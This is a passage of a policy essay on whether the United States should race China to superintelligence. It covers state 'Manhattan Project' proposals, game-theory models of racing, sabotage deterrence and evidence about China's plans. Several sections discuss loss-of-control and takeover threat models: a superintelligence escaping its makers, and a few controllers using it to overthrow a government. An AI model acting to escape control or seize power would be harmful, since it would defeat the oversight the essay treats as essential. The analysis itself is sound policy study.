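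In November 2024, all 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved a report to Congress whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI. The commission wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The recommendation does not cover merging the companies, guarding their secrets, or controlling the finished system.

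Axios (2025) asked two of the commissioners about the danger of losing control of AGI. One, Michael Kuiken, replied that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and that people would have to confront the risks along the way. His answer assumes that whichever government builds AGI will control it, which was the point in question.

Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence that China was racing "threadbare". Kuiken told Axios that America should assume China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for its intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. That is a sensible precaution, but it would justify racing no matter what China was doing.

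The second proposal, in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), is much more detailed. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces soldiers, AI researchers and former intelligence officers. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, so America has no real lead until it secures them. One former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre, and the data centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months.

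Harris and Harris would have the state do three things:

- slow down China's progress, including through offensive operations that begin on the project's first day
- protect American research against theft and sabotage
- work towards superintelligence that people can control, but only once the research is secure

Under the proposal, the Department of Energy would probably be in charge, because it knows about supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear secrets. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists consulted for the proposal doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, so the companies would still do the building. Private investors would keep paying for more capable models and would earn a return on any that were safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

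The third scheme already exists. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order that describes a race for technological dominance and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". It directs the Department of Energy to combine government data and supercomputers into a platform for scientific AI, with models for particular sciences and AI agents that test hypotheses. The order does not mention AGI. The Department of Energy (2025) says the aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

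By October 2026 Genesis had 297 projects. The Energy Department gave 12 of them $159 million for work on fusion reactors, RNA, geothermal energy and similar subjects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is just the administration's name for AI. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) describes the programme's head, Darío Gil, rejecting reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis. Such a dispute would be surprising in a project with trillions to spend.

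None of the three is the project Aschenbrenner described. The commission shares his goal but leaves out most of the security and control that made him want a state project. Harris and Harris come closest to his design, but the government hasn't adopted their proposal. Genesis has been compared to the Manhattan Project and is run by the department that Harris and Harris would choose, but it supports scientists who use AI and leaves the race to AGI to private companies.

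Those companies have already secured the money. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* estimates that the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost, as a share of the economy, would equal about $100 billion today, roughly what investors had committed each year to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone. So a state project would mainly add protection and authority.

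### Life inside a state project

A researcher at a frontier company can live in San Francisco, change jobs and talk fairly freely with friends at other companies. Aschenbrenner expects a state project to bring extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a sealed facility for handling secrets, and less freedom to leave. Under the rules Harris and Harris describe, investigators would ask researchers where they have travelled and where their relatives live. Security staff would monitor communications and could inspect personal phones and laptops.

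Clearances would also divide colleagues. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier companies were born abroad, and that many are Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris want a faster way to vet and hire foreigners, but they warn that Chinese intelligence puts pressure on ethnic Chinese researchers, including some American citizens, through their families. The project would therefore turn away people who have spent years helping to build the same models and who believe just as firmly in democracy. Officials would decide who could act on the argument for beating China, which anyone working at a private company can do now.

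Secrecy would reduce professional stigma, because former colleagues could hardly criticise work they knew nothing about and the people inside would all have accepted the mission. But it would also leave a worried researcher with fewer people to consult and no way to speak publicly. Harris and Harris want whistleblower protections, a duty to report problems, and constant direct contact between overseers and technical staff. Many of the researchers they met complained that their companies already stopped them from talking to the government, so some might find it easier to raise concerns in a state project.

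Under a government chain of command, officials who answer, at least indirectly, to voters would make the largest decisions instead of company executives. A researcher could then say that an elected government had decided to build the system, but would still bear some personal responsibility. Aschenbrenner himself counts generals who refuse illegal orders among the safeguards of democratic government, and scientists should presumably be as willing as generals to act on their conscience.

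He ends by telling researchers who "get the call" that it will be their duty to serve the free world and all of humanity. A call from the government would help bridge the gap between "democracies should build advanced AI" and "I must help build it". Someone whom officials had picked for a team of a few hundred would have good reason to think their contribution mattered. Harris and Harris expect many of the best researchers to accept the hardships because they already see the work as a calling. But the government has made no such call, and an engineer who describes a job at a private AI company as national service is claiming a status that exists only in the proposals.

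### Objections and replies

The advocates worry about concentrated power. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee who oversaw the project for four years might wield more power than any leader in history. Aschenbrenner argues that private control would be worse, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He adds that nobody keeps nuclear weapons in check by letting many companies own them, and that courts, legislatures and constitutions have restrained governments for centuries. He would also require Senate confirmation for the project's key officials.

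This reply relies on people whom superintelligence could replace. Generals can stop an illegal order because an army can't fight without them. In his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner warns that obedient robot soldiers and police would free a dictator from any fear of a coup. An American president could have the same machines. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone would find such power hard to resist, and hopes America's constitutional tradition would hold. A merger would also remove the competition that now stops any one AI company from becoming too powerful.

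Harris and Harris have a better answer, because they accept that the constitution wasn't designed for this. They want the project to require several people's approval for major decisions, bar anyone from questioning highly persuasive systems alone, and be able to halt development if control looks too difficult. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) likewise proposes seven safety features for a government-run project. But such checks take time, and Harris and Harris also want speed and a very small circle of people who know the secrets. The more seriously the project's leaders take the race, the more pressure they will face to weaken the checks.

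The Manhattan Project is also a poor comparison. The wartime government could hide its sites in remote places, but everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that a superintelligence data centre would use too much power to conceal. Operators of a superintelligence could give it almost any instruction, which it might not carry out as intended, while operators of a nuclear weapon choose little beyond where to aim and whether to launch. AI companies already have the researchers, chips and customers, whereas the wartime government had to assemble much of what it needed.

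Kuiken points out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme also worked through contracts with industry. Aschenbrenner adds that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and that Boeing used its experience with bombers to develop the 707 airliner. These are fair points about organising and funding a large project, but they don't help with control, which is the biggest difference between a bomb and a superintelligence.

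Finally, a project that China is sure to notice may provoke it. Harris and Harris accept that China would speed up its own work and try to slow down America's, but they doubt that it could do much more than it already does. They cite its spying and a commitment of 1 trillion yuan to AI infrastructure, which they value at $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices. The commitment shows that China is investing heavily in AI, but not that it is racing to superintelligence. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote as if that race had yet to begin, warning about what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". If he was right, announcing an American Manhattan Project could well prompt China to start racing.

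Harris and Harris's stronger reply is that a private company close to superintelligence would also alarm China. A government that feared such a system would care more about what the system could do than about who owned it. But a state project that declared lasting advantage as its aim and ran operations against Chinese laboratories from the first day would give Beijing little reason to hope that America's intentions were harmless. Harris and Harris say that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China seriously today. They would still have the project develop tamper-proof chips that could let each country check the other's compliance without trusting it.

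## Whether racing serves the nation that races

Racing to build advanced AI could be bad for the world but good for the country that wins. Many people who argue for racing admit that it is dangerous but say that holding back alone would be more dangerous. That is a claim about national self-interest. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, can be used to test it by showing which beliefs make racing sensible.

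### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if they cooperated, but each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the case for racing with the payoffs below. Higher numbers are better, and America's payoff comes first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
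| America races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America's payoff is 4 if it races and 3 if it holds back too. If China races, America's payoff is 2 if it races and 0 if it holds back. So America races in either case. China has the same payoffs and also races, so both get 2 when they could have had 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back wouldn't by itself change this outcome, because each side would gain by breaking it.

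The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the real situation is closer to this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| America races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, America now does better by holding back too (a payoff of 5 rather than 3). If America expects China to race, it still does better by racing (1 rather than 0). Neither country gains by racing while the other holds back, but fear that the other will race can still start a race that neither wants.

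With these numbers, America should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that China will do the same. Katzke and Futerman use a more optimistic table, in which mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2 and mutual racing 1, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. They conclude that an agreement would hold even if inspections were far from perfect. That conclusion depends on the size of the numbers, which nobody has measured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to trust only the order of their own numbers, and a government can't work out from the order alone how good its inspectors need to be.

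### How likely and how bad a catastrophe must be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, if the winner can control its AI, the winner gains W and the loser loses the same amount. There is a probability p that the winner can't control its AI, in which case everyone loses D. If neither country builds, both get 0. A country that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which is more than 0 only if p is below W/(W + D).

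The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of catastrophe is below a certain threshold, and a stag hunt if it is above. The threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That figure fits only someone who thinks human extinction is about as bad as winning is good.

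How much a country would suffer by losing doesn't change whether it should hold back when it trusts its rival to do the same, because then it isn't in danger of losing. But it does affect how sure the country must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good and has a 20 percent chance of happening. On the essay's assumptions, America should hold back if it is at least 44 percent sure that China will. If losing hurts twice as much as winning helps, it needs to be about 55 percent sure. Fear of Chinese domination is therefore a good reason to demand better inspections, but not by itself a reason to reject an agreement that inspectors could check.

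People who favour racing can dispute the inputs. If winning would secure free government for centuries and cure most diseases, then W, the value of winning, is enormous and the line rises. If good engineers can make the risk of catastrophe very small, p is below the line. Restraint also depends on both countries believing that p is above the line. If America puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and China puts it at 2 percent, China may still expect to gain by building alone, and America, knowing this, will build too.

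*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) sets this problem aside by assuming that both countries see the same benefits and risks. In its model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Countries in the model tend to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create the conditions for cooperation.

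### Why close rivals cut corners

Tables like these treat racing as a yes-or-no choice. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how careful each competitor will be once everybody is racing. Each team gets a random level of skill and chooses a level of caution between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a caution of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

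A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that becomes slightly less cautious is slightly more likely to win, and slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Each team reduces its caution until the two effects balance, at a level of μ/(en), where μ is the highest possible skill, e is how much teams hate their rivals, and n is the number of teams. (If this exceeds 1, the teams are completely safe.) So teams are less cautious when they have more rivals or hate them more, and more cautious when skill matters more.

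With an enmity of 1 and skill ranging from 0 to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

In this example, more knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's skill is public, the leader reduces its caution just enough to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it, so its caution depends on how far ahead it is. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and skill ranging up to 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to gamble.

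Some of the model's results support the case for a democratic lead. When skill is public and the leader's advantage is at least as large as the enmity, the leader takes no risks, which agrees with Anthropic's view that a wide lead is safer than a narrow one. Merging American companies, as Aschenbrenner wants, would also help in most cases. The dangerous situation is a close race between hostile rivals who can see how close it is. However, the model doesn't let competitors choose not to build, and it assumes that enough caution removes all danger.

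*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent chance that the winner's superintelligence causes a catastrophe, which could be worse than defeat. The rational choice depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with how good a safe victory is, and on which state is ahead.

Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about how to build the technology. By the paper's formulas, both states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses if it trusts the other to do so, as in a stag hunt. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Both thresholds fall if the prize is smaller or there is more doubt about how to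 build the technology.

A large lead produces a different result, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states behave alike, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader then does best to pause, even though the state behind will race and raise its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. So a nation well ahead can sometimes serve its own interest by being cautious, even without an agreement.

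"Pausing" here means building more slowly and with perfect safety, since a state that pauses can still win. This differs from a moratorium, which would build nothing, and from a real careful project, which would still carry some risk. Roussel and colleagues also point out that a nation isn't a single player. An American president faces an election within four years, so racing may suit a government even when it harms the country.

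### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these beliefs combine. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and a safe victory as a loss of 0. A nation that races is sure to win, but its hurried AI causes a catastrophe with probability h, so its expected loss is h.

If the nation takes care instead, its rival wins with probability r. The careful nation's AI would cause a catastrophe with probability c, and the rival's with probability k. If the rival wins and keeps control of its AI, the careful nation loses d from the rival's dominance, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. The expected loss from taking care is therefore (1 − r)c + r(k + (1 − k)d).

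If h = 0.20, c = 0.05, k = 0.20 and d = 0.30, the loss from a victory for the rival is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 0.44.

| Chance that the rival wins if the nation takes care | Cost of care | Cost of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| 0.38 | about 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.50 | 0.245 | 0.200 |

So care is better than racing if the rival's chance of winning is below about 38 percent. For a person who thinks the rival's dominance would be as bad as a catastrophe (d = 1), the break-even point is near 16 percent. If a hurried build had more than a 44 percent chance of catastrophe, care would be better even if the rival were certain to win. If care made the AI no safer, so that c was also 0.20, racing would be better whenever the rival had any chance of winning. Two people who agree completely about China can therefore disagree about racing because only one of them thinks extra time makes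 AI much safer.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that America make its AI systems more resilient and develop defences against enemy AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This would reduce d, another of the numbers in the example, and so reduce what a country loses by taking care.

Katzke and Futerman give a similar example in which a state rationally builds. America thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build if it doesn't. It considers Chinese domination as bad as a catastrophe. Building therefore carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and abstaining carries a 20 percent chance of an equally bad outcome, so America builds. An agreement would make abstaining the better choice only if it brought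 the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

The calculations so far assume that the rival behaves the same way whatever the nation does. In the earlier case where the rival has a 50 percent chance of winning against a careful nation, racing looks better, with an expected loss of 0.200 against 0.245 for taking care. But the result changes if racing alarms the rival into hurrying, so that it wins a quarter of the time and its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected loss from a rival victory is then 0.51, and the expected loss from racing is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.51, or about 0.278, so care is better again. If taking care also kept the rival calmer and cut its chance of winning to 30 percent, the expected loss from care would be only 0.167.

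A supporter of racing can reply that the rival will hurry anyway, so a careful nation would face the more dangerous rival too. If that rival beats a careful nation 60 percent of the time, the expected loss is 0.326 from being careful and 0.278 from racing, so racing is the better choice. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether China would slow down if the United States did or race regardless.

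### Larger risks and a smaller prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the pro-racing view: AGI is near, it brings a decisive advantage, a nation's safety depends on who has it, and a rival is racing or likely to. These are close to the rivalry argument's first four premises. Proponents often add that AGI's benefits are worth having early, that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make AI safe, and that AI will soon speed up its own development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant much of this for the sake of argument and still conclude that racing is against a nation's interest.

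Critics of racing object first that it carries more risks than its supporters admit. An AI might seize control, but people might also misuse an obedient AI, a frightened rival might start a war, repeated shocks might break down society's ability to cope, or humans might hand over decisions little by little until they no longer govern. Making AI obey its owners addresses only the first risk. The others require laws, agreements and new habits, which take time to develop. Racing also wastes part of the safety research that racers rely on, because discovering that a model is dangerous does little good if nobody is willing to stop. And if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers get half as long to work with each generation of models before the next arrives.

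A supporter of racing can answer that months are a poor measure of safety research. One month with thousands of AI systems that are excellent researchers might achieve more than two years with today's models. But companies in a race would be tempted to use those systems to build the next model. The better answer is that America would face most of these dangers anyway if China raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a nation should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, and they say no real government has that certainty. That is a fair point, but many supporters of racing believe they are close to it.

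The philosophers also object that winning the race may bring less advantage than expected. An AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a country whose best AI is at level 15, but not one at level 29. Such a wide gap is hard to open, since catching up is often easier than advancing, and military power also depends on making large numbers of weapons. One reply is that AI-driven research could turn a lead of a few months into many levels, and Rendall and colleagues think the work of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this. But AI that improves so quickly is also the hardest to control, so the country that opened the gap might not benefit from it.

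Their last objection is that nations have better options than racing, especially agreements on testing, safety rules and limits on development, enforced by inspections and penalties. In their tables, the extra risks lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, and doubts about the prize lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, which only makes it equal to mutual restraint. The game becomes a stag hunt only when the promise of cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

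This gives supporters of racing grounds to object, because they mostly agree that a working agreement would be valuable but doubt that anyone can get one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that penalties would have to be very strong and that few people have proposed any in detail. But they also understate their own case by subtracting nothing from the value of racing alone for the risk of catastrophe in their tables. An AI that escaped its makers would be just as dangerous if only one country had been racing.

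Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about inspections. They argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and can check compliance without learning other secrets. A project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which satellites could see, and a country that hadn't yet built superintelligence wouldn't depend on it. But companies also train their most advanced models for ordinary customers, so an inspector may struggle to say when a commercial project becomes a forbidden one. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make inspection harder still.

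### Attack and sabotage

A rival that believes it is losing can also try to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumption that superintelligence would defeat every army and nuclear deterrent, and ask what China would do if it believed this too. If its spies could steal American research, China would keep up; otherwise, it would have a strong reason to attack before America finished.

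America could avoid this only if China didn't understand what was at stake, couldn't tell how close America was, or expected to win. If China didn't understand the stakes, America would have no one to race against. Hiding such a large project from China would be very hard. And if both countries expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman argue that even a project that survived to the end would leave America with two more dangers. An AI can only outclass every army and every other AI if it improves extremely fast, which leaves its makers very little time to learn how to control it. If they did learn to control it, the few people in command of it could overthrow their own government and end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

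This argument works best against people who expect a decisive military advantage, and is much weaker against people who only want democracies to keep a lead. Its choice between theft and war is also too stark, because security could slow thieves down without stopping them, and China could be very worried and still not attack. Katzke and Futerman also say that any non-negligible chance of disaster would make both countries prefer that nobody builds, but this doesn't follow. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is far from negligible but still below the break-even point of 10 percent.

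Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that a nation that races risks losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They give several reasons to doubt that anyone would launch a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless research. But they think a government might still attack if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, and they compare this gamble to the risks America took in the Cuban missile crisis.

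They also describe how a race could lead to war without a deliberate plan to stop the other side. Governments might let machines make nuclear decisions because humans are too slow. Since AI is much harder to count than missiles, both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is an obvious place for such a crisis. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) weighs whether the greatest danger comes from such uncertainty before AGI or from the race itself.

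Supporters of racing see the chance of losing as a reason to try harder. Military automation might also continue without a race to superintelligence, and a Chinese AI could escape control as easily as an American one. The usual answer to the danger of losing control, which Aschenbrenner gives, is that a healthy lead gives America time to be careful. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China won't attack before America wins, and that America will then be able to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences.

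The case for racing also assumes that Washington would use its lead to improve safety, and critics see little sign of this from the Trump administration. The incident hotline with Beijing is a small sign of concern. Even someone committed to racing could accept one of the critics' suggestions, sharing safety methods with China, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. America did something similar when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

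*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes using the threat of attack to prevent the race. Each country would be ready to disable any rival project that came near superintelligence, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every government expected such attacks, none would gain by racing alone, and the temptation that drives the prisoner's dilemma would disappear.

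A country in the race would naturally respond by making its data centres too secure to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might work, since even in wartime few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. But if it did work, its rival could stop the project only with missiles, and a government that wrongly suspected a secret project might fire them. Deterrence also fails if one side doesn't realise the other takes the threat seriously. Algorithms and chips would also keep improving, until a project no longer needed a large data centre that anyone could find and disable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage, at best, to delay superintelligence, and can't say whether the extra time would be worth the risk of war.

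If sabotage is as cheap as the former special forces operator told Harris and Harris it is, neither country can count on finishing a race the other wants to stop. A careful project would be just as vulnerable, because a rival with satellites can see the size of a data centre but not how cautious its engineers are.

### A lead that can be stolen

A lead in AI is worth little if the other side can copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which companies at level 5 can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. In July 2025 they put the leading AI companies at level 2 or 3 and thought a few months of quick fixes wouldn't get them to level 4 or 5. At level 2 or 3, a capable government that wanted a model badly enough could probably steal it.

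Theft can make hurrying pointless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that America could build a powerful system in 24 months if it was careful or 18 if it hurried, and that China would need 30 months alone. If Chinese agents copied the system a month after it was finished, America would have a one-month lead either way. Hurrying would have raised the risk of catastrophe and given China the system six months sooner.

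Supporters of racing have some good replies to the risk of theft. A stolen model comes without America's chips or the people who know how to improve it. China would also get only one version, which might be out of date within weeks if American AI were improving quickly enough, although China could use it to speed up its own research. AI may also become better at defending computer networks than at breaking into them, though nobody yet knows whether it will.

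The threat of theft doesn't favour slow development either, since a careful country also loses its time for testing if its model is stolen. So, as Harjas argues, both a country that races and a cautious leader have reason to secure their systems before advancing further.

But America could steal from China too. If the country in second place can copy the leader within months, coming second is only a temporary setback, and much of the reason for racing disappears. To justify a race on these grounds, one has to believe both that China could protect its winning system from American spies and that American companies, whose security was so weak in 2025, will be able to protect theirs from China.

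## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

People who want America to race often argue, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out, that China would race whatever America did, so diplomacy has little to offer. They seldom argue that a race would be worth starting. Game theory can't settle whether China would race regardless, because that depends on what China wants and what it can build.

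People use "race" to mean three different things. A country can compete in AI by trying to have better models and more customers than its rivals. It can try to build superintelligence. Or it can try to build superintelligence because it expects to dominate every other country permanently. Countries can compete fiercely without expecting to dominate each other, as Japan and America did in the car market in the 1980s. China certainly competes in AI, but that alone isn't enough to support the race version of the rivalry argument.

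### What the Chinese state has planned

In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. More recent plans are mostly about using AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the country's industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The article also finds no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

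Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, wrote in a 2025 article for The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that it was unclear whether the country's leaders wanted it. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In April 2025, China passed a law promising private companies stronger protection, which suggests looser state control.

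China's support for open models is further evidence that it is not racing to superintelligence. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish the weights of powerful models for anyone to download, and the government encourages this. A government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would have good reason to stop them. However, a country in second place has ordinary reasons to give models away, such as winning foreign customers, and it could stop if it took the lead.

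These plans are weaker evidence than they first appear, because a strategy for spreading AI through industry might leave out AGI even if a separate AGI programme existed. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, with a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious and adds that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less momentous than "AGI" does in English. Still, the plan goes further than the AI+ Initiative.

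Transformer also cites as reassuring an article in which China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, rather than to a decisive weapon. But a government can regard AI as a general-purpose technology and still be very afraid of falling behind in it. The steam engine was such a technology, and British steam-powered gunboats helped to defeat China in the First Opium War.

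### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective, and they name Alibaba and Meta as established companies explicitly working towards superintelligence.

Transformer replies that Chinese companies spend far less on superintelligence than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair because it uses Zhipu, a young company, rather than Alibaba, one of China's largest. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, makes a better argument. He thinks Chinese developers are competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and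 the use of AI in physical machines. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese companies built its models into products ranging from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners.

Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that training ever larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, think a true AGI would need to interact with the physical world. A government taking advice from such scientists has less reason to rely entirely on enormous data centres.

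None of this shows that the companies are seeking world domination, since an executive may want AGI to sell more cloud computing. But the Chinese state has great power over private companies and could take control of what they built. If superintelligence brought a decisive advantage, a system Alibaba built for commercial reasons could be as dangerous to America as one the army ordered.

### Who says that China is racing

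In the strongest version of the race story, China is racing America to superintelligence and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh examined this version and concluded, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat, though they accept that some people who tell the story believe it.

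The finding shows that the story has less support than its popularity suggests. If a company executive, a senator and a think tank are all repeating an American claim about China, they are not three independent sources on what Beijing wants. The story may still be true, even if the people telling it benefit from being believed.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepts part of the argument for a race. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that AI might at some point let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. He therefore disagrees with Amodei and Aschenbrenner more about what China is trying to do with AI than about what AI could do.

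### The case that China will race

Aschenbrenner's version of the argument doesn't depend on China already racing. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* series, he predicts that China will have a clear path to being competitive once its leaders understand what AGI means, unless American companies greatly improve their security. Plans from 2024 and 2025 can't refute this prediction, because it is about what Beijing will do after it changes its mind.

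When Xi Jinping met Trump in November 2026, he called on both countries to make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Leaders don't make this request about ordinary technologies such as electricity, so it suggests that China's leaders are now thinking about much more powerful systems than the AI+ Initiative describes. The request is consistent with either fearing superintelligence or wanting it.

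China could also be hiding a project, as America hid the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't obviously racing "in public". But they point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The American government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race for survival.

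The evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI and that some of its companies are aiming at AGI, but that its government has not visibly committed itself to superintelligence, let alone to dominating the world with it. China could change its plans within a few months, but building chip factories takes much longer, so its capacity is a better guide than its plans to what it could do in the next year or two.

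### What China is able to build

Anthropic and Parrack both estimate that the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as doggedly following the Americans at a varying distance. According to the article, they would probably follow closely even if an American company built superintelligence, so America might not have it to itself for long.

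The gap in computing power is much larger. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much as China. That figure doesn't show how much Chinese companies can use, because they also rent American chips in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to close this loophole with restrictions covering overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

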